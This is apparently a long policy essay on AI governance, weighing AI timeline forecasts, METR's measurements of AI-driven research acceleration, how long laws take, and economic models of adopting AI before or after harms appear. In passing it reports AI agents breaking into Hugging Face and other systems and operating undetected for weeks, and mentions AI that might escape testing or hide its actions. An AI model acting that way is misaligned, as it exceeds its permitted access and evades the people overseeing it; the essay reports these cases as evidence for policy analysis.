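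A more specific worry is that government testers depend on the companies they test. The British institute runs a fund of more than £27 million for research on controlling AI, to which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute also relies on developers for access to unreleased models. A government that wants the option to act against a company needs testers who can risk annoying the company, and a legal right of access to its models would help.

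Private governance may still require public capacity, although some people argue that it would make that capacity unnecessary. Ball's plan for private certification, for example, includes a competent public office to supervise the certifiers. Winter and Bullock accept that private auditors may be quicker and more skilled than civil servants. But if one company ignored a voluntary standard during an emergency, the others could not force it to comply.

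### Unused capacity and misused capacity

Governments might never need this capacity. Winter and Bullock concede that most of their measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled. The waste would be mainly public money, and that risk is easier to accept for an office costing tens of millions than for the nearly unlimited spending they would allow.

Capacity can also go unused when it is needed. Transformer describes the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable as the result of a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and business leaders. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models only days earlier, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but the center's findings seem to have had little effect. Nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to the center. More staff and better tests would not fix that,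 so a government that wants its experts to influence decisions has to give them a formal role in making them.

The opposite fear is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock compare granting such powers to handing someone a hammer and hoping they don't start imagining nails. They answer that reports, whistleblower protection and hiring do not lend themselves to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They accept that flexible agency rules give the public less say than legislation does, but think an unprepared government is more likely to make drastic decisions in secret.

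They take the risk of a government using AI to entrench itself more seriously, so they left out broader emergency powers for the executive, a measure long popular in AI governance. They point to a contract dispute in which, in their view, the Department of War appeared to be misusing emergency powers to punish Anthropic for its negotiating position. But in a real emergency, the government might need to do the same things, such as forcing a company to change a model. One of their suggestions is to let officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

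Their reply works better for some measures than others. An agency that is good at testing models gives a president little new power over citizens, but politicians can still influence what it tests and publishes. The Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought this might bring the center more prominence and money, while critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress its findings. Winter and Bullock offer supervision by elected officials as a safeguard against overzealous regulators, but it doesn't protect against elected officials who misuse the agency themselves.

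### When should governments use the option?

Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate once the need is clear, for example because transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They don't specify what evidence would make it clear or who should decide. One commenter on Bullock's AI Frontiers article called this the harder problem. Another pointed out that some harms never produce a clear signal. A hiring program might rank an applicant 47th instead of 12th, or a bank relying on a model might charge someone 0.4 percent more for a loan. Nobody sues over one such decision, even if AI systems make millions of them.

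More information may not settle whether to adopt rules, because people can interpret the same evidence differently. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, supporters of early rules could argue that rules were now needed. Narayanan and Kapoor instead took what happened as evidence that people can discover dangerous behavior before it does serious damage. A well-staffed agency could have established sooner what the agents did, but that would not have settled how much danger the public should accept.

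Bullock expects governments to act in bursts. He told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while, until capabilities increase and something frightens or hurts people. Trained staff would be most valuable then, when legislators are in a hurry and might otherwise copy the first bill they are given. But the strategy depends on the event doing limited damage and leaving time to respond. It gives much less protection against the kind of AI-enabled coup that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, because the people who could have used this capacity might no longer be in charge.

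## How soon transformative AI might come, set against how long laws take

Whether governments can safely wait depends on how soon transformative AI will arrive and how long a law or an agency takes to start working. Forecasters disagree widely about when it will arrive. The time laws and agencies need is easier to measure, because several governments have now taken AI rules from a first draft to enforcement.

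### Forecasts from 2026

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects transformative AI very soon. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This roughly means AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

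The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May, the institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Together, these answers imply a roughly 20 percent chance by 2039.

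Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Experts in the same survey were asked how large AI's effects would be by 2040, and on average they gave a 35 percent chance that the effects would be at least as large as agriculture's, a threshold close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is an average and the other comes from medians, but the experts apparently thought AI could transform society before it outperformed professionals in every office job.

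In a July 2026 question list from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the median date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. To count, the system must also be able to assemble a model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date even if AI had already taken over most office work. The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was instead about machines being able to fully automate every occupation, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the answers should have been much closer.

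Many forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he had shortened this to two or three years, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. He has acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments take AI more seriously.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved at least as much. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated the date in three ways, based on the length of tasks AI could do, how much it sped up programmers, and AI companies'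 revenue. The results were similar, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, new evidence from Anthropic suggested that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount that his version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance. The agreement between the methods was weaker evidence than it seemed, perhaps because the same people had chosen the inputs to all three.

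METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives another reason for caution in its note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Changing one assumption in the AI Futures Project's earlier model, about whether progress on longer tasks speeds up, could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Most of the recent forecasts of AI's capabilities have been too slow. In October, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) checked predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to think 2050 may be too late a forecast for transformative AI. They are weaker evidence about when AI will change society, which people have found harder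 to predict. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and concludes that none is reliable enough to establish or rule out that AGI will arrive soon.

### Is progress speeding up?

Much of the evidence for short timelines comes from METR's time horizons. METR has people and AI models attempt the same tasks, and it measures each task's length by how long the people took. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80 percent of the time. In May 2026, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had expected a best result of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, so the model had nearly reached their forecast before the survey closed. They forecast 8 hours for 2030. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow from Mythos's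 level to 8 hours in less than six months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated that it was growing by about 15 points a year. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. By that rule, growth of 15 points a year doubles the horizon every four months, which matches METR's trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, mainly because of models built to reason through problems.

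Both measures favor tasks with answers that a computer can check, which is also why AI companies can train models intensively on code and mathematics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. An AI researcher needs this kind of judgment to decide which experiment is worth running.

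The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic's internal data, which the company let METR study for 11 weeks. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. Its main result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

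Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. The estimate also relies heavily on models Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in speed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

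Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave governments relying on one company's data and one nonprofit's reading of it.

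*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy, which is for AI to double the pace of progress. Until then, skeptics could point out that it had not. Anthropic based the claim on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the filing, it had published an assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic therefore expects a sustained doubling, but the public evidence for it is still thin.

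### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators added them during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start that same month. An amending law, which took effect days before they were due, postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review.

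California was much quicker. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. Wiener had introduced its predecessor, SB 1047, in February 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Counting that attempt, the law took almost two years.

A new public body can also start work fairly quickly. Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, and it was testing unreleased models by November 2024. The institute needed no new statute because it cannot order companies to do anything. An agency that must write binding rules may take longer, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did.

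| Measure | Counted from | Working from | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fines for general-purpose models | proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU duties for most high-risk systems | proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| California's SB 53 | bill, January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| British tests of unreleased models | taskforce, April 2023 | by November 2024 | at most 1 year 7 months |

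Regulators who do not need a legislature's approval can move faster still. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, reports that China issued rules for synthetic content on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules soon proved inadequate, and new ones for generative AI took effect the following August. Neuillé presents this as a warning about how quickly rules become obsolete. But the mistake did China little harm, because its regulator replaced the rules within nine months. Getting a law right the first time matters more for a parliament that needs five years to pass one.

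### How much can change in the meantime?

During a two-year lead time, a measure that doubles every 4 months goes through six doublings and grows 64-fold. One that doubles every 7 months grows about 11-fold, and one that doubles yearly grows 4-fold. The differences become enormous over the time it took the EU to gain its power to fine developers:

| Lead time | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every year |
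|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8-fold | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| 5 years 3 months | 55,000-fold | 512-fold | 38-fold |

The Mythos preview has a time horizon of about 3 hours. Two years later, time horizons would reach 12 hours on the slowest of these trends, 33 hours on the middle one and almost 200 hours, or about five working weeks, on the fastest. On the fastest trend, a law drafted for an assistant that can do a morning's work might therefore take effect when AI can complete a month-long project.

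These figures describe benchmarks, and AI's effects on society need not grow at the same rate. One reason is that measured growth depends on the scale. Under Naam's rule of thumb, a 64-fold increase in time horizon corresponds to a 30-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index stood at about 161 in August, so the same progress would be an increase of less than a fifth. Neither scale measures how many jobs AI could do or how much damage it could cause.

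Benchmark tasks are also much tidier than real work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use by their own staff, Naam estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from the Epoch index would put that task length at 33 times the OpenAI figure. Some of that gap comes from how METR times its tasks, since a specialist might finish them up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers it uses for comparison. Even a tenfold correction would leave the index's estimate about three times as high as the OpenAI figure.

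A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real-world performance would reach today's benchmark level in less than two years if it improved as fast as benchmark performance. People disagree about whether it is improving that fast. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicted. That covers only five months at one company, but evidence of this kind would show whether benchmarks exaggerate how soon AI can do research by itself.

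When AI makes people faster, the value of what they produce doesn't necessarily rise as much. In METR's May survey (2026), people who used AI tools reported working about three times as fast, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model claimed on average to be about 12 times as productive, but the company's models improved only about twice as fast. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan, so writing code was evidently not the only constraint on releases. Firms also need time to reorganize around a new technology, which is a large part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case for waiting.

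These delays do not hold back attackers, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, and they matter less to an AI company that automates its own research.

### When preparation has to start

If a safeguard takes L years to set up, work on it has to start at least L years before transformative AI arrives. Nobody knows when that will be, so at any moment the chance that it is already too late to start equals the chance that transformative AI will arrive within the next L years.

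A government should therefore decide what chance of being late it can accept, find the date by which transformative AI is that likely to have arrived, and start L years before then. Planning around the median forecast means a 50 percent chance of being late, which few people would accept for a safeguard against a catastrophe.

A forecaster might put the median date for transformative AI at 2050, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts do, and also see a 10 percent chance of it arriving by the end of 2030. If a law takes five years, planning around the median means starting at the end of 2045. To keep the chance of being late to 10 percent, the legislature would have had to start by the end of 2025. A two-year measure could wait until the end of 2028, and a one-year measure until the end of 2029. So someone who thinks transformative AI is probably decades away may still have good reason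 to start slow measures now, while quick ones can wait a little longer.

If a legislature began a five-year law in December 2026, the law would not work until the end of 2031, so the 10 percent chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2030 is not a reason to start it. The legislature needs something faster for that possibility. The case for the five-year law rests on the 40 percent chance that AI will arrive between 2031 and 2050, which averages 2 percentage points a year. Each year of delay therefore adds about 2 points to the chance that the law will be late. Whether that delay is worth avoiding depends on how much harm the law would prevent, what it would cost, and what legislators could learn in the extra year.

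A nationwide pause should have to meet a higher standard than a requirement to email a report, because it is far more burdensome. Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional in 2025, guessed that AI with far greater abilities would first appear between 2029 and 2035. He would let this guess influence his personal decisions, but he wanted much more confidence before recommending a policy with real burdens. A small chance that such AI will arrive can justify a light measure but not a burdensome one. Small probabilities are also the least trustworthy part of a forecast, since a single outcome is little evidence of whether the right figure was 10 percent or 2 percent.

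Governments could safely wait for a warning if it reliably came at least L years before transformative AI, but Anthropic's experience suggests it might not. In November, the company told investors that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration in its own research until afterwards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. The public learned of this possibility on November 5, nearly four months later. A government that waits for such a signal has to allow for that delay on top of the L years.

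The relevant arrival date also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety rules should follow capabilities, while labor policy can follow the economic data. If they are right, the date could be years later for a program for displaced workers than for a security rule.

### How timelines change priorities

If AI takes over AI research in 2027, most new laws will come too late. Even a legislature as quick as California's would need until about the end of that year to finish a bill it took up in January. Short timelines therefore favor steps that companies and heads of government can take within weeks, such as pausing large training runs, letting outside evaluators into laboratories and protecting models from theft. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause and governments to then negotiate an international agreement. They think China could probably steal the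 method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. If they are wrong about the date, a pause might end long before the danger appeared or hold back useful technology for decades.

Longer timelines make slow investments more worthwhile, such as reforming how governments hire experts or building the trust a treaty requires. Leicht argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that detailed proposals for superintelligence are premature because nobody knows enough about the systems or the governments that would have to control them. He would first prepare for the political upheaval that human-level AI could cause. He wants researchers to work with political parties and unions on job losses before the issue becomes too divisive, and he wants other countries to have access to advanced AI so that they feel less threatened by the countries that build it.

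Leicht's plan assumes a considerable gap, probably of years, between human-level AI in wide use and superintelligence. He acknowledges that most of his argument does not apply to a rapid intelligence explosion. Lifland and colleagues expect one soon, so they disagree with him both about when human-level AI will arrive and about whether there will be time to write rules afterward.

Since nobody can be sure who is right, governments need measures that are useful in either case. Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it would be too slow should AI arrive in 2027, and equally bad if it would fail should AI take longer. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Ball is much less inclined to regulate, but he also favors "no regrets" policies, which are worthwhile whatever happens with transformative AI.

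Hiring skilled government testers is probably the best example of a policy that is useful whether transformative AI comes soon or late. Testers can examine the hacking abilities of current models, and they would already be in place if progress suddenly accelerated. If transformative AI didn't arrive until 2050, the $84 million a year that IFP wants for CAISI would have paid for 24 years of testing, at a total of about $2 billion. Incident reports and better defenses for hospitals and power grids are also useful either way, since AI agents are already breaking into computer systems. A licensing law is a harder case because it might prevent a disaster in 2028 if a legislature could set it up in time, but by 2045 it might be screening for dangers that no longer matter.

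## Whether it is safer to act before harm appears or to learn from use

A legislature that waits usually knows more about the technology it regulates. That is a reason to delay a law, but it can equally be a reason to delay the technology, so that people don't come to rely on AI before they understand its effects. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s and have recently applied the results to AI. Their models differ on how quickly society should adopt AI, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how people discover harm.

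### The value of keeping a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. They found that if people will later learn more about what the land is worth in its natural state, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, called option value, because they can still build on it once they know. Fisher explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that this benefit doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even someone who cares only about average outcomes should take it into account.

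Suppose a country could let an AI system run its power grid. A safe system would bring the country $10 billion a year, and a faulty one would cost it $30 billion a year. Experts put the chance of a fault at 20 percent. For simplicity, the example covers only two years and assumes that nobody can remove the system once the grid depends on it.

If the country adopts the system now, it gains $2 billion a year on average (80 percent of $10 billion minus 20 percent of $30 billion), or $4 billion over two years. If it instead waits a year while engineers find out whether the system is faulty, it will adopt the system only if it is safe. It then has an 80 percent chance of gaining $10 billion in the second year, which is worth $8 billion on average. The system would pass a standard cost-benefit analysis now, because $4 billion is better than nothing, but waiting is worth twice as much. If the engineers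 learned nothing during the year, waiting would be worth only $2 billion, so the option value is $6 billion.

OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, lists three conditions for waiting to have such a benefit: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If a country could remove a faulty system after a year, and would then gain an average of $2 billion in the first year and $8 billion in the second, it should adopt the system at once. Early results on the irreversibility effect covered simple cases such as all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, though it can fail when people are very reluctant to trade consumption now for consumption later.

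Option value isn't always large enough to matter. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but ordinary questions, such as how to count the benefits to other countries, mattered considerably more.

Not passing a law also has option value. Pindyck (1998) points out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that regulation has sunk costs, such as equipment that companies cannot resell, which is a reason to wait, but that the damage it prevents may be permanent, which is a reason to regulate early. According to Sims in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, the irreversibility of policy costs is often the larger effect in environmental policy.

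This explains how both sides of the AI debate can appeal to option value. ICLE wants legislatures to hold back because laws are hard to repeal, while supporters of early rules want companies to hold back because AI may be hard to remove. Sims's finding does not show which danger is greater for AI, and the answer probably differs between laws. A company can easily stop reporting its test results if Congress repeals the requirement, but one that dissolves under the Sanders and Casar bill cannot easily start again.

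### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Lensman used similar reasoning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) to ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology like AI. In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that use the new technology cannot switch back. For instance, schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm students' education.

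The model uses the following symbols. The values are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for AI.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| μ | current probability that there will ever be a disaster | 0.2 |
| λ | yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there will be one | 0.1 |
| η | probability that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back | 0.5 |
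| Q_O, Q_N | quality of the old and new technologies | Q_O/Q_N = 2/3 |
| g_O, g_N | yearly growth of each quality | 0.01 and 0.03 |
| α | how well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| ρ | yearly rate at which society discounts the future | 0.05 |
| δ | the sector's yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of Q_N | varies by sector |
| L | the damage threshold: a sector should adopt if its δ is below L | calculated below |

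People become more optimistic as time passes without a disaster. The rate at which their belief changes is

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

At λ = 0.1, it takes about eight years without a disaster for μ to fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

Before a disaster, a sector should use the new technology if the extra output is worth more than the expected loss. In the working paper that Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) circulated under the same title, this is equation 6:

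αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the sector's yearly gain from switching. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and leaves the sector stuck. The bracketed expression is the loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's forgone future output plus the new technology's future damage minus its output. Acemoglu and Lensman assume here that δ is at least as large as α, so after a disaster society would want to switch back wherever it could.

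If α and η are the same in every sector, the damage threshold follows from equation 7:

(L − α)/(ρ − g_N) = (α − Q_O/Q_N)/(μλη) − (Q_O/Q_N)/(ρ − g_O)

In the example, μλη is 0.01, so the right side is 33.3 minus 16.7, or about 16.7. Multiplying by ρ − g_N, which is 0.02, and adding α gives a threshold of about 1.33. A sector should adopt the new technology only if a disaster there would do less damage each year than 1.33 times the sector's output. If δ were spread evenly across sectors from 1 to 5, as in the published paper's illustration, about 8 percent of sectors would meet this condition.

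If the new technology grew by 4 percent a year instead of 3, the threshold would fall to about 1.17, and only about 4 percent of sectors would qualify. With growth of 3 percent and μ at 0.1, the threshold would rise to 2, and 25 percent of sectors would qualify.

For a given ratio of the new technology's quality to the old one's, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. This is partly because damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a sector that cannot switch back suffers more. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it. Over time, however, faster growth also widens the new technology's lead, which makes it more attractive, and early on this effect can be stronger than the reasons for delay.

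The published paper qualifies the draft's result further. According to its abstract, faster growth means slower adoption only if damage is large as well as proportional to the technology's productivity. In sectors where a disaster would do less damage than the technology's output is worth, faster growth favors faster adoption. In the published paper's example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

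Both growth rates are modest compared with the industrial revolution, let alone MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade. The model cannot handle much faster growth, because it requires growth to stay below the discount rate. It also covers the use of a technology, not its development, so it has little bearing on whether a company should train an AI system that might escape during testing.

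The model supports staggered adoption more than a general pause. Companies bear only part of the damage, so they adopt too quickly and sometimes in the wrong order. Disinformation, for example, might be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. A tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems, but a regulator would need to know a great deal to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a simpler rule that lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keeps it out of high-risk ones until it has proved fairly safe. In their model, a well-designed rule of this kind would always do better than no regulation, though it would not be perfect.

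### If harm appears only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They defend this simplification on the grounds that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2025) argues in a reply, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, that the case for delay depends on this assumption. If harms show only when people use AI, delaying its use also delays finding them.

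The power grid example shows how much the assumption matters. The table gives the average gain over two years from each choice. The right-hand column shows the gains if using the system everywhere for a year reveals any fault and waiting reveals nothing.

| | People learn as time passes | People learn only from use |
|---|---|---|
| The country can remove the system | adopt now: $10 billion; wait: $8 billion | adopt now: $10 billion; wait: $2 billion |
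| The country cannot remove it | adopt now: $4 billion; wait: $8 billion | adopt now: $4 billion; wait: $2 billion; start with half the grid: $4.5 billion |

Waiting is best only if people can learn about the system without using it and could not remove it later. If they can learn only by using it and cannot remove it, a limited start is the best of the choices shown. If half the grid used the system, the country would have an even chance of detecting a fault within the year, and would be stuck with half the damage if it found one.

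The earlier manuscript, Gans (2024), adds that a trial can make sense even for someone who expects the system to lose money on average. If the chance of a fault were 30 percent, the system would lose the country an average of $2 billion a year. But a one-year trial across the whole grid would be worth $5 billion if the country could remove the system afterwards if it proved faulty. The country would lose an average of $2 billion in the first year, then have a 70 percent chance of gaining $10 billion.

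Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, a paper that he revised in January 2025, gives a formula for how use changes people's beliefs. If the probability of harm was μ, and a share I of the economy has used the technology without harm, the new probability is

μ(1 − I) / [μ(1 − I) + 1 − μ]

If the probability of harm starts at 0.2, it falls to about 0.11 after half the sectors have used the technology harmlessly, and to 0 after all of them have. A harmless pilot in a tenth of the economy would lower it only to about 0.18. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, with λ at 0.1, it would take about seven years to fall from 0.2 to 0.11, whether or not anyone used the technology.

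The formula assumes that harm appears quickly and that people recognize it. If chatbots weaken children's reasoning in ways that show only after ten years, a first year in every school without visible harm is weak evidence that they are safe. A lack of visible harm is also weak evidence that AI agents are safe if they can hide what they do. The agents in the 2026 break-ins operated undetected for weeks, so the absence of bad news during that time was misleading.

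### Which harms tests can reveal

The choice between early restrictions and learning from use depends mainly on whether people can discover a harm without widespread use, and then on whether they can reverse it. AI's harms differ on both points, so neither approach is right for AI in general.

In his manuscript, Gans calls discovery before release "lab learning" and thinks it works when a product behaves in the laboratory much as it does in the world. Governments already rely on this when they test drugs. A model's ability to help design a pathogen or break into a server partly meets this condition, because testers can give it the task and observe the result. A company also cannot recall every copy of a model once it has published the weights, so the case for testing for these dangers before release is strong. The 2026 break-ins complicate that case somewhat because the tests themselves did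 damage, so the tests need rules too.

It is hard to test in a laboratory how people will respond to AI. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless until everyone uses it, when it has broader effects on behavior. Generative AI may make students less motivated in the short run but give them new ways to learn over time. The effects on jobs also depend on how employers, workers and competitors respond. A regulator who waited for laboratory evidence on such questions could wait indefinitely. Introducing AI in some schools or regions first would produce better evidence, provided that someone measures the results and the early users can stop.

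Some harms appear only in use but are fairly easy to reverse. The racial bias in the hospital algorithm is an example, since the manufacturer could largely correct it. But patients missed out on care in the meantime, and Gans's model adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. A government that follows the model should at least pay for audits and compensate the people harmed.

Countries can also learn from one another's experience. A small country might reasonably let others try a risky system first, but Gans notes that when countries wait for each other in this way, they tend to learn too little overall.

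He leaves out the concentration of political and economic power because it is not at all clear that laboratory tests or use could guide policy on it. The omission is significant for transformative AI because, after a coup of the kind MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, people could no longer act on what they had learned.

### Liability or restrictions in advance

Even if people learn about a technology's harms by using it, the law still has to give companies a reason to avoid those harms. "Regulating the Direction of Innovation", by Gans, compares four policies: making companies liable for damage afterwards, taxing use of the technology by an amount equal to the harm, banning its use, and banning research on it. Gans finds that liability does at least as well as the tax, the tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on research does worst.

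Bans can prevent improvements that would make a technology worth its harm. Suppose a technology provides $10 billion in benefits and does $15 billion in damage. People should stop using it for now. But if further research could double the benefits without increasing the damage, a ban would take away the reason to do that research. The tax leaves room for such improvements. But the government can tax only a technology it knows to be harmful, so companies may move to an alternative whose dangers nobody has discovered yet. Liability also discourages careless use of the alternative, because companies know they will have to pay if it turns out to be harmful.

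The comparison favors learning from use less than it first seems. In Gans's model, the government bans a technology only after use has shown it to be harmful, whereas the AI bans that legislatures are now considering would apply before anyone has used the technology. Gans accepts that stopping an untried technology may be worthwhile when an alternative has proved safe and the harm is likely or large, but he leaves that case aside.

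Liability also works only if companies can pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion considers a project with a 1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $500 million. It has a financial reason to proceed if it expects to earn more than that. Gans shows that such limits on what a company can lose can lead to too much use of a dangerous technology, and concludes that the case for prohibition gets stronger when the harm is so large that no likely improvement would make up for it.

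Liability can also discourage useful innovation. The manuscript of his reply cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability law. A legislature that prefers lawsuits to licenses still imposes a cost on companies, though that cost is harder to predict.

Gans makes a good case for liability when the damage is moderate and the victims are identifiable, as when a faulty AI agent causes a bank losses. But supporters of early rules for frontier models worry mostly about damage that no company could pay for.

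### Harms too large to learn from

Learning from use works only if people can apply the lesson afterwards, which they could not do if a disaster killed everyone or permanently ended human control. Acemoglu and Lensman find that when adoption is irreversible, a small chance of very large damage can justify a longer delay, even if the expected damage is small.

In the simplest model in *The AI Dilemma* (2023), by the economist Charles Jones, AI makes the economy grow quickly but adds a small yearly risk of human extinction. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep what it has gained. If the economy grows 10 percent a year and the yearly risk is 1 percent, it makes sense to continue as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption. If they start by valuing it at six times, society should continue at first. But people value survival more as they get richer,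 and society should stop if that multiple reaches ten.

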